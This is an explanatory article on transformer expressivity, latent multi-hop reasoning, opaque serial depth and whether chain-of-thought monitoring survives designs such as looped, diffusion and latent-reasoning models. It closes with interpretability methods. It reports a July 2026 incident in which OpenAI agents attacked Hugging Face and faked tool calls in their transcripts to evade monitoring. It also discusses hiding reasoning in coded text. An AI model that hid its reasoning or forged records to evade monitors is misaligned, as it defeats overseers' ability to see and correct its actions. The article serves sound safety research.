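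The problem is hard only with at least five cups. With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, as with the lamp. With three or four, the problem splits into stages in which order doesn't matter, and circuits of fixed depth can handle these. Rearrangements of five cups can't be split this way.

Merrill and colleagues show that many tasks have the same structure as the cups problem, such as tracking who holds which coin after a series of trades, or which value each variable has in a Python program. They also convert the problem into chess, with each move written as a pair of squares. Standard chess notation includes the type of piece too, which may make the board easier to track.

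### What written steps and extra layers add

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes the stricter assumption that each number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that even the lamp problem is outside AC⁰. The theoretical limit therefore depends partly on the precision one assumes.

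If it writes T intermediate steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided its embedding size grows slowly with input length. Roughly, each written token can record the output of one gate for later steps to look up. In the paper's experiments, writing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on combining rearrangements and on repeated squaring. Transformers with few layers benefited most, as one would expect if they had too few sequential steps.

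*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how many written steps are necessary. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what the model can compute. Under standard conjectures, the model still can't always decide whether a traveller can get from one city to another using a list of one-way flights. A number of steps proportional to the input's length adds much more. For a list of 1,000 swaps, that means writing roughly 1,000 tokens instead of ten.

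Extra layers are more effective than that comparison might suggest. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve problems like the shell game, and can determine whether two points in a graph are connected, if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard conjectures, a fixed number of layers isn't enough for either problem.

### Why the theorems say little about a particular model

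The limit applies to inputs that can grow without end, but every real model has a maximum text length. If one round of merging takes two layers, 40 layers are enough for 20 rounds, which can track about a million swaps. The largest common context windows hold about a million tokens. A large model that loses track of the ball after 50 swaps therefore has enough layers in principle, and the TC⁰ limit doesn't explain its mistake.

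More likely, the model didn't learn the parallel method during training. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* reports that transformers could be trained successfully on this kind of task at close to the depth required in theory. But those transformers were trained on the task itself, while a language model learns mostly from ordinary text, which rarely contains long lists of swaps.

The theorems also concern the worst case. A network that fails on some lists of a given length may still be right on nearly all the lists users give it. For example, if the last 900 of 1,000 swaps don't move the cup with the ball, a model could answer correctly after following only the first 100.

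A high score can also be misleading, because a network may track less than the full state. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) analyses summaries that treat several states as the same. A network that computes only whether the number of swaps was odd or even narrows the 120 possible arrangements of five cups to 60. It could then identify the full arrangement twice as often as chance while having no information about which cup hides the ball.

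### Why many recurrent layers share the limit

A classic recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function at every step, can solve the shell game with one layer. S4 and Mamba, two well-known state-space models, also read the swaps in order and carry a state from one to the next, but Merrill and colleagues prove that they are confined to TC⁰, just like transformers.

S4 and Mamba both update their state by the rule h ← Ah + Bx, with no nonlinear function between steps. The final state is therefore a sum in which each Bx term is multiplied by the A of every later step. In S4, A is the same matrix at every step, so these products are powers of A. In Mamba, A depends on the input but only multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, and the order of such multiplications doesn't matter. Threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product at a fixed depth.

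To remove this limit, the grid A must depend on the input and also move information between the numbers in the state. Suppose the state is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) when the ball is at position 3. To swap positions 1 and 3, A must exchange the first and third numbers, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A single layer of this kind, built by Merrill and colleagues, learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, while S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. The new layer could still be trained in parallel, but in 2024 it was not known whether such designs would be practical in large language models.

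The delta rule from the previous section comes close to this. We can rewrite it as

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ,

where I is the grid that leaves everything unchanged. Take one row of the state, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), with the key (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and a value of zero. With β = 2, the update exchanges the first and third numbers, exactly as the game requires. With β = 1, it replaces both by their average and gives (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), so the ball could be in either place. As long as β is at most 1, no key produces a swap, because the update can only preserve or shrink parts of the old state. Some later designs therefore let β go up to 2. Someone reading a specification should check this range before concluding that a recurrent layer can track a changing state.

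Uncertainty makes tracking rearranged objects much harder. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear recurrent network can track n objects with a state of n − 1 numbers if every rearrangement is certain. If each swap happens only with some probability, a complete record needs one number for every possible arrangement, which is 120 numbers for five objects and about 3.6 million for ten.

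### Testing models on chains of facts

To find out what a trained model does in one pass, researchers have it answer immediately and count the correct answers. One common test asks for a fact that depends on another fact, and each link in this chain is called a "hop". A model may answer correctly without following the chain. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" could easily guess that answer, so they excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

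*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out memorised answers by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Both cases require two hops in the same network, so a shortage of layers can't fully explain the failure. How a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use that fact partway through a calculation.

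Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). A typical two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The best results for three of the models were:

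| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, all models were at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have raised the score, and the unusual format could have lowered it.

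Recalling the facts was a large part of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts. When Greenblatt supplied the facts as tables in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than three quarters of the four-hop questions.

Greenblatt also asked for sums of several facts, which a model can recall in parallel. Models did better on these than on chains with the same number of facts, which fits the theory, but the difference was smaller than he had expected.

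### Filler tokens

The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions was 18% instead of 34%.

Filler gives the model 300 more positions at which it can compute in parallel and store intermediate results to use in its answer. But filler can't lengthen the sequence of steps as a chain of thought does, because the numbers are fixed in advance and so don't carry any result from the upper layers back to the first.

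This ability is fairly new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common tests, but warned against assuming the same of larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* later reported that in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, moving the filler tokens' stored keys and values from one question to another moved the answers too. The filler positions must therefore have held information that the models used.

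### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does much better than earlier models when it has to answer at once. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares it with GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of tasks, including these:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains of up to ten hops | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
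| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The 897 mathematics problems apparently come from Greenblatt, who had earlier found that filler tokens and repeating the question help models with mathematics too. For Astra, ten filler tokens added 2 percentage points, 100 added 9.5, and 500 added 12.4, with no further gain at 1,000.

The study also estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's was 3 minutes. Astra's is hard to determine because it solved at least 98% of the problems in ten of the task sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. A direct calculation gives 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper bound. When the study added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes,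 with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. But the horizons for individual task sets ranged from hours down to 15 seconds for KenKen, so a single number doesn't show how uneven the abilities are. According to the study's summary, the UK AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using only mathematics. Even the low end of the range would be a surprise, because the same group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

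Rohan Subramani wrote 24 new questions to check whether Astra had simply seen the test problems in training. One asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to an airport, the airport serves a capital city, and the capital lies on a river through Albert Einstein's birthplace. Subramani then replaced the beginning of the chain with its answer, one piece at a time:

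| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, which suggests that it follows the links rather than recalling a finished answer. Subramani puts its limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol. These figures are rough because he ran each version only 20 or 50 times and picked the examples he found most instructive. Both models also failed completely at decoding a short cipher, even when given an example.

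Astra's architecture may account for part of the improvement. Fortune (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Subramani suggests that looping could help particularly with chains of facts. If a fact is stored in the early layers but the question that calls for it only becomes clear in later ones, an ordinary transformer has already passed the layers where it could look the fact up, while a looped one runs them again.

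OpenAI hasn't confirmed the design. Raschka considers looping highly likely but attributes most of Astra's success to better training and data. He also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra differs from the other models in these comparisons in training and possibly also in architecture, so the tests can't separate the two explanations.

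## Judging how much unwritten reasoning a design allows

The more a model can work out in one pass, the less it has to write down. This matters for safety because developers supervise models partly by reading their chains of thought. Usually a second model reads these for signs that the first is cheating on a task or following instructions an attacker has slipped into its input. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) points out that such behaviour often shows only in the chain of thought, and that monitors with access to it do much better than monitors without. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what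 had happened.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A standard transformer can return a result from a late layer to an early one only by writing it as a token. Korbak and colleagues argued from this in 2025 that if a task needs more steps in a row than one forward pass provides, the model has to write down some of its intermediate results, and a monitor can read them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this argument.

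Even if the argument holds, the text could still mislead a reader. A model that follows a ball through 1,000 swaps has to record the ball's position somewhere, but it could write "blue" for position 4 and "red" for position 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that nobody can detect them. The text is readable mainly because the model first learned to predict human writing, so its words tend to keep their usual meanings. In tests so far, models have struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that they could solve only with a chain of thought.

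It also doesn't follow from the argument that the text contains all of the model's reasoning. A model can take many steps between two tokens, and it needn't write down a plan that fits into a single pass.

### Opaque serial depth

The *opaque serial depth* of a model is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations rather than layers, because people disagree about what counts as a layer. An elementary operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so together they count as one step. Numbers can be added in pairs, so adding four numbers takes two steps and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

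Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

| Stage | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add only 2 to the total, because each of the last two stages would need one more round of adding. A third hidden layer of four neurons would add 4.

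A program may compute a function in more steps than necessary, so the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives the same results. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table with the right answer for every possible input would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand. The bound is 4,490 for the 1B model, which has 26 layers, and 11,662 for the 27B model, which has 62. The length of the text has little effect on these bounds. For the 1B model the formula is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8.

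They also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code within seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high. It gives 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so this is weak evidence for their conclusion that mixtures of experts have less depth. Engels and colleagues later ran the same program on two Gemma 4 models and got the opposite order, with 21,235 for the 26B mixture of experts and 13,750 for the 31B model without experts.

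The differences between designs are much larger. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens, and K the number of reasoning steps a model takes without writing anything. The formulas leave out constant factors. The example has 64 layers and a width of 4,096.

| Design | Depth grows with | 65,536 tokens, K = 1,000 | 131,072 tokens, K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
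| Transformer that reasons in text | L (log T + log D) | 1,792 | 1,856 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 787,200 | 1,573,632 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | K L (log T + log D) | 1,792,000 | 3,712,000 |

In a transformer, a chain of unwritten reasoning can only go up through the layers. In a recurrent network, it can also pass from each token to the next. With continuous latent reasoning, it returns from the last layer to the first at every step. If a model can also store unreadable activations and use them in later conversations, the number of layers, the width and the length of the text no longer limit how much unwritten reasoning it can do.

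The recurrent row applies to layers that have to take their steps one after another, which many current recurrent layers don't. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mamba and delta-rule layers can also combine their steps in parallel. Their depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's, so the word "recurrent" in a specification is not enough to put a model in that row.

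### Deciding what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide, though both leave room for judgement. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find at a given point. The other is to ask whether training rewarded imitating human text at that point, or only being useful to the next stage of the network.

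Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replace these with a fixed standard. A point counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned in its first stage of training to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The outputs still come only from that original vocabulary, apart from a few markers with a defined meaning.
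- Nobody has since modified the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data, for example as text that encodes its activations.

*NLS depth*, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth, is the longest path between natural-language-rooted nodes. Developers can calculate it before training from the planned architecture, training method and use.

The two papers disagree about some designs. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, and instead of choosing one, it feeds back a mixture of their embeddings in those proportions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable because it still consists of tokens. It is unreadable under the NLS rules because the model never received mixtures like this in its first stage of training. After 1,000 such steps, the NLS count of unwritten reasoning is about 1,000 times the Brown-Cohen count.

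For a standard transformer with L layers of width d and a text of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers of width 16,384, and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 126 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 11,340. Doubling the text would add 126. Running the text through all the layers twice would add another 11,340.

Figures from the two papers can't be mixed. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 4,490 in the other paper, because each of their elementary operations can do more and they run more of the computation in parallel. Dividing one paper's figure for a new model by the other's figure for an old one would therefore give a false measure of the change. They recommend that a company that keeps a model's architecture secret report the model's depth as a multiple of a known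 model's, using the same method for both.

Across open models, they found that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. It rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model needs about 16 times as many to be twice as deep. If past trends in training computation continue, depth would double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

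Two models don't fit this pattern. Kimi K3 is deeper than its number of layers suggests because some of its layers are recurrent, and Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek V4 Pro is deep for a harmless reason. Every layer repeats a small calculation many times to make each row and column of the model's mixing weights add up to 1, which adds about 12,200 to the depth. The calculation handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't contain any reasoning worth monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth.

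NLS depth also doesn't reflect changes to the text after the first stage of training. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the figure stays the same. This is deliberate, since nobody can predict legibility before training, and a rule that demanded tidy text could lead companies to train models to write text that is tidier but less honest. The measure also leaves out how much computation runs in parallel. A thousand agents that exchange unreadable activations could do a thousand times as much unread work as one agent, with little more depth.

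### Looped transformers

One can judge how much unwritten reasoning a new design allows by tracing every way a result from the last layer can get back to the first. In a looped transformer, it returns directly at the start of each repeated pass. Ouro-1.4B, a small open model, has 24 layers and was trained to run them four times. Each token therefore goes through as many steps as in a 96-layer model, although the model stores the weights of only 24 layers. It can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one token and the next.

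Usually this multiplies the depth by the number of passes, but it can become far larger in some variants where the passes share one key-value cache. The first pass over a new token can then use what the last pass computed for the previous one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this makes the longest unread path grow with every token of the text, as in a classic recurrent network.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight such models with about 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Every pass ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output step can turn the state after each pass into a predicted token. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the answer's tokens were final after the first pass. Huginn, the largest, was the exception and changed its predictions gradually. Only 33% of its tokens were final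 after one pass, and 90% were final only after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes.

More passes didn't always help. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy at predicting the next token of mathematics problems fell from 60.5% to 58.0% when it ran for six passes instead of the four it had trained with. The models' predictions didn't change noticeably more often on harder problems, except for Huginn's in arithmetic. These results are evidence against the idea that every extra pass is a hidden step of reasoning.

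These results are weaker evidence that looped models are easy to monitor. A predicted token shows what the model is about to write, but not why. In most of these models, 73% to 88% of the change in the probabilities came after the top token was final, and a list of top tokens doesn't show what that later computation was for. The researchers didn't test whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the intermediate states. They also cite earlier work that looked for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn and found no clear one.

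The study did find a difference between looped models that receive the prompt only at the start and those that receive it again at every pass. Ouro-1.4B, which receives it only at the start, refused 73% of safety-related requests normally but 25% after random noise twice as large as the starting state was added. Only 12 of the 73 answers that changed from a refusal followed the harmful request, and many of the others answered a misread version of it. Models that receive the prompt at every pass hardly reacted to noise 50 times as large as the state. Knowing only that a model is looped is therefore not enough to predict how it behaves.

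### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Several safety researchers objected when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further. The loop runs between tokens, so a looped model can still write as many tokens as before, and Kahn is mistaken in writing that its final answer is its only readable output.

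OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to these concerns on X that the depth of current models, explicitly including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement at length. Pachocki added that monitoring chains of thought is fragile and getting harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes to the architecture.

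If the figure is right, it counters the worst fear, that Astra does most of its reasoning unseen. A model with 32 layers that runs twice has the same depth as one with 64 layers that runs once, and according to the post, the first is no more worrying than the second. But comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

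Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors, objected that Pachocki's statement covers only the current setting. If users or developers can raise the number of passes with little or no further training, a low number today offers little assurance that it will still be low next year. An ordinary transformer has no such setting. The concern is realistic, because Huginn's developers ran it with up to 64 passes after training it with an average of 32.

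Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no unread path is longer than 100,000 operations. He estimated that the longest path through one pass of GPT-3 is about 400 operations, so his limit would allow about 250 passes. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers limits of this kind nearly worthless. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth guarantees something useful only if it is very low.

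Tests of models without a chain of thought support Irving's caution. According to the post, models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without writing out their reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post warns that other differences between the models may have distorted this estimate, and that repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

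Evading a monitor may not take much hidden reasoning either. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. A model that could plan such a forgery in hidden reasoning could then think further in places the monitor doesn't check. The post's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust plan of this sort, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough.

OpenAI's tests found that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible cause, while Pachocki's statement points to other causes. Telling these causes apart would require a version of Astra trained the same way but without loops, or at least tests of Astra with different numbers of passes.

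### Latent chains of thought and full-bandwidth transformers

*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the Astra dispute, describes the written token as a bottleneck because it carries much less information than the activations that produce it. This gives developers a reason to remove the text.

COCONUT, a method from Meta, lets a model reason without writing tokens by feeding the final activations back into the first layer as if they were the embedding of the next token. With 1,000 such steps, the chain of unwritten computation is 1,000 times as long as in one pass. Training also makes these activations harder to read. When a model writes a token, choosing that token interrupts the gradient, so training can't directly adjust how an earlier pass expresses its results to suit a later one. In COCONUT, the gradient flows through all the steps, so training can shape the activations into whatever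 form is useful to the network.

A related method, abstract chain of thought, still uses discrete tokens but adds new ones that have no meaning in any human language. The model may write a long series of these, and a monitor could record them all without learning anything. Such tokens therefore count as unreadable under NLS depth, although each carries no more information than a word.

A *full-bandwidth transformer* writes ordinary tokens and also passes a continuous state from each step to the next. Its output can look like a normal chain of thought while much of the reasoning happens through the continuous state. Checking only whether a model produces readable text would miss this. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that even fairly small models of this kind would be far deeper than the largest open models that reason in text. Their calculations are for hypothetical models and show how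 much unread reasoning the design permits, not how much a trained model would do.

### Text diffusion

Google's DiffusionGemma writes a whole block of tokens at once. It starts from random tokens and revises the block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the current tokens to the next step, along with a vector for every position that averages all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "8" a probability of 70% and "9" a probability of 30%, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "8" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "9".

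If nothing between the steps counts as readable, the model's depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model on which it is based. If the states between steps do count, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the larger figure to about a third.)

Engels and colleagues investigated which figure is appropriate. They removed information from the vectors so that only tokens with a probability above 3% stood out, and the model did just as well on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so its performance doesn't seem to depend on any information hidden in the rest of the vector. They then examined the tokens that remained in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% were the final token for that position or a nearby one, or were similar to one of these, so most of the surviving information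 consisted of guesses about the answer.

In another test, a monitor had to infer facts about the model's reasoning from its written output, such as whether a change to the prompt had influenced the answer. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. This may be weak evidence about diffusion itself, because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in many blocks, one after another, like an ordinary language model.

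A reader can also see the states between steps without understanding the reasoning. Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer before explaining, DiffusionGemma first settled on 9, then filled in the explanation, and then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The finished text therefore shows the correct answer before the explanation, even though the model reached it afterwards.

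In another case, the model had to continue a series of numbers but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The digit was a necessary step in the calculation, but a monitor that checks only the final text would miss it.

### Avoiding such designs or learning to read them

The argument for keeping the text bottleneck is that it works without any understanding of the network's internals. Sheffield and colleagues consider existing methods for reading activations too immature to replace chains of thought, and expect them to work less well as models grow. Models with a lot of hidden reasoning might follow several lines of thought at once, or use concepts that have no human name. Companies would also find it hard to give up such a design once it had made their products better or cheaper.

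DiffusionGemma is the best evidence for the other side, because its design looked almost 29 times as opaque but turned out to be largely readable. But Engels and colleagues warn against extending the result to other models. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, which keeps them close to words, while COCONUT's states aren't constrained in this way. Heavy reinforcement learning could also make DiffusionGemma's successors harder to read.

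A company could keep the bottleneck by rejecting every design in this section and still lose the ability to follow its models' reasoning. Reinforcement learning can make ordinary chains of thought less legible, and if Pachocki is right, they are already becoming harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to depth.

Present evidence supports treating hidden states as unreadable until someone shows otherwise for the model in question. Engels and colleagues' first experiment is a good way to test this, because it reduces the states to something people can read and checks whether the model still performs as well. For DiffusionGemma, this justifies using the lower figure for depth, at least until its training changes. Even without such an experiment, it is clear that 1,000 latent steps allow far more unread reasoning than one pass. But when a model loops only two or three times, the difference in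 depth is too small to judge from the architecture alone, so developers have to measure what the model can do without writing and what a monitor misses.

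## Finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour

Researchers can find out what a network's hidden states do only by examining the trained network. The field that does this, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to trace behaviour back to particular parts of a network. Most studies follow four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the probability the model gives to a certain answer.
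2. Find activations that go with the behaviour.
3. Change those activations while the network runs.
4. Check whether the behaviour changes as expected and unrelated behaviour stays the same.

Many explanations rely only on finding an activation that accompanies a behaviour, but such an activation can be present without contributing to the behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, including Spanish. They could read the word "Spanish" from the model's activations both when it had to name the language and when it only had to continue the text. They then replaced the activation for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.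 But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have used other activations for that.

### Reading intermediate predictions

One way to find relevant activations is to ask what the model would predict if it stopped early. The *logit lens* takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the model's last step to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. For the toy transformer and the text "Paris is in", this gives:

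| Point in the network | "the" | "Paris" | "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "in" | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| After attention | 60% | 19% | 8% |
| After the feed-forward block | 17% | 5% | 74% |

Attention brings in information about "Paris", but "France" becomes likely only after the feed-forward block.

The early layers of a deep network may represent a concept with different numbers than the last layers do, and the logit lens then produces nonsense. The *tuned lens* corrects for this by training an extra matrix of weights for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

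Their own method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 texts gives a grid J for each layer. The lens then computes

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where h is the residual stream, norm is the model's final normalisation and W is its output grid. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Because J includes effects on later tokens, the lens can also pick up words that the model might write later.

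### Ablation and patching by hand

In *ablation*, researchers remove part of a network and measure how the output changes. Setting the output of the toy model's attention head to zero lowers the probability of "France" from 74% to 10%, the same as skipping the whole layer. But zeroing an activation can create a state that never occurs in normal use, and any network may fail in such a state. Researchers therefore often replace the activation with its average over many texts.

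*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Take the shorter text "is in", for which the head's output is (0.67, 1). The neuron in the feed-forward block computes 0.67 − 1 + 2 − 2 = −0.33, which ReLU turns into 0, and "France" gets only 8%. We now copy activations from the run on "Paris is in" into this one:

| Copied from "Paris is in" | Head's output | Neuron's activation | Probability of "France" |
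|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.67, 1.00) | 0 | 8% |
| Head's output | (0.86, 0.42) | 0.44 | 74% |
| Neuron's activation only | (0.67, 1.00) | 0.44 | 73% |
| Head's output, with the neuron held at 0 | (0.86, 0.42) | 0 | 8% |

Copying the head's output is enough to make the model predict "France" even though "Paris" isn't in the text. The last two rows show that this effect passes through the neuron, because the neuron alone produces almost the same result and the head has no effect without it.

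The result depends on which two texts we compare. The neuron also needs the 2 it gets from the embedding of "in", but the patching experiment can't show this because both texts end in "in". Using a text that ends in a different word for one of the two would show it.

### Curves and cars in a convolutional network

In a convolutional network, each channel is a map of the image, so an investigator can see where a channel is active and how strongly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They use *feature* to mean a property of the input that the network tracks, and *circuit* to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them.

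One group of channels in InceptionV1 seems to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with a separate channel for each orientation. Olah and colleagues tested this in seven ways. Four of the tests concern what activates a channel:

- Images that they generated to activate it as strongly as possible contained curves.
- The photographs that activated it most contained curves in the expected orientation.
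- It responded to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When they rotated a picture, its response faded and the channel for the next orientation took over.

The other three concern the weights. The weights leading into the channel implement a sensible way to detect curves, and later channels use its output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights by hand according to their explanation, the result behaved much like the original. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later reconstructed the algorithm from the weights as a separate artificial network. The channels might still respond to things other than curves, but such responses must be rare or weak.

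Convolution makes the weights easier to interpret because each one corresponds to a position. For example, a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early detector of short curves to a later detector of longer ones. If both detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later detector adds up short curves that lie along a longer one. Short curves with the opposite orientation get negative weights.

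A channel in a deeper layer detects cars by combining car windows in the upper part of its filter with wheels in the lower part. Suppose the filter gives windows a weight of 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels the reverse. A car then scores 2, and an upside-down car scores −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Anyone can test this explanation by checking whether the channel stops responding when a photograph of a car is turned upside down.

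The same network has separate channels for dog heads that face left and right. The two kinds of channel suppress each other over several layers, and later channels respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have relied on any mix of eyes, fur and snouts.

### More features than neurons

In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly respond to dogs, with no channel for cars alone. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

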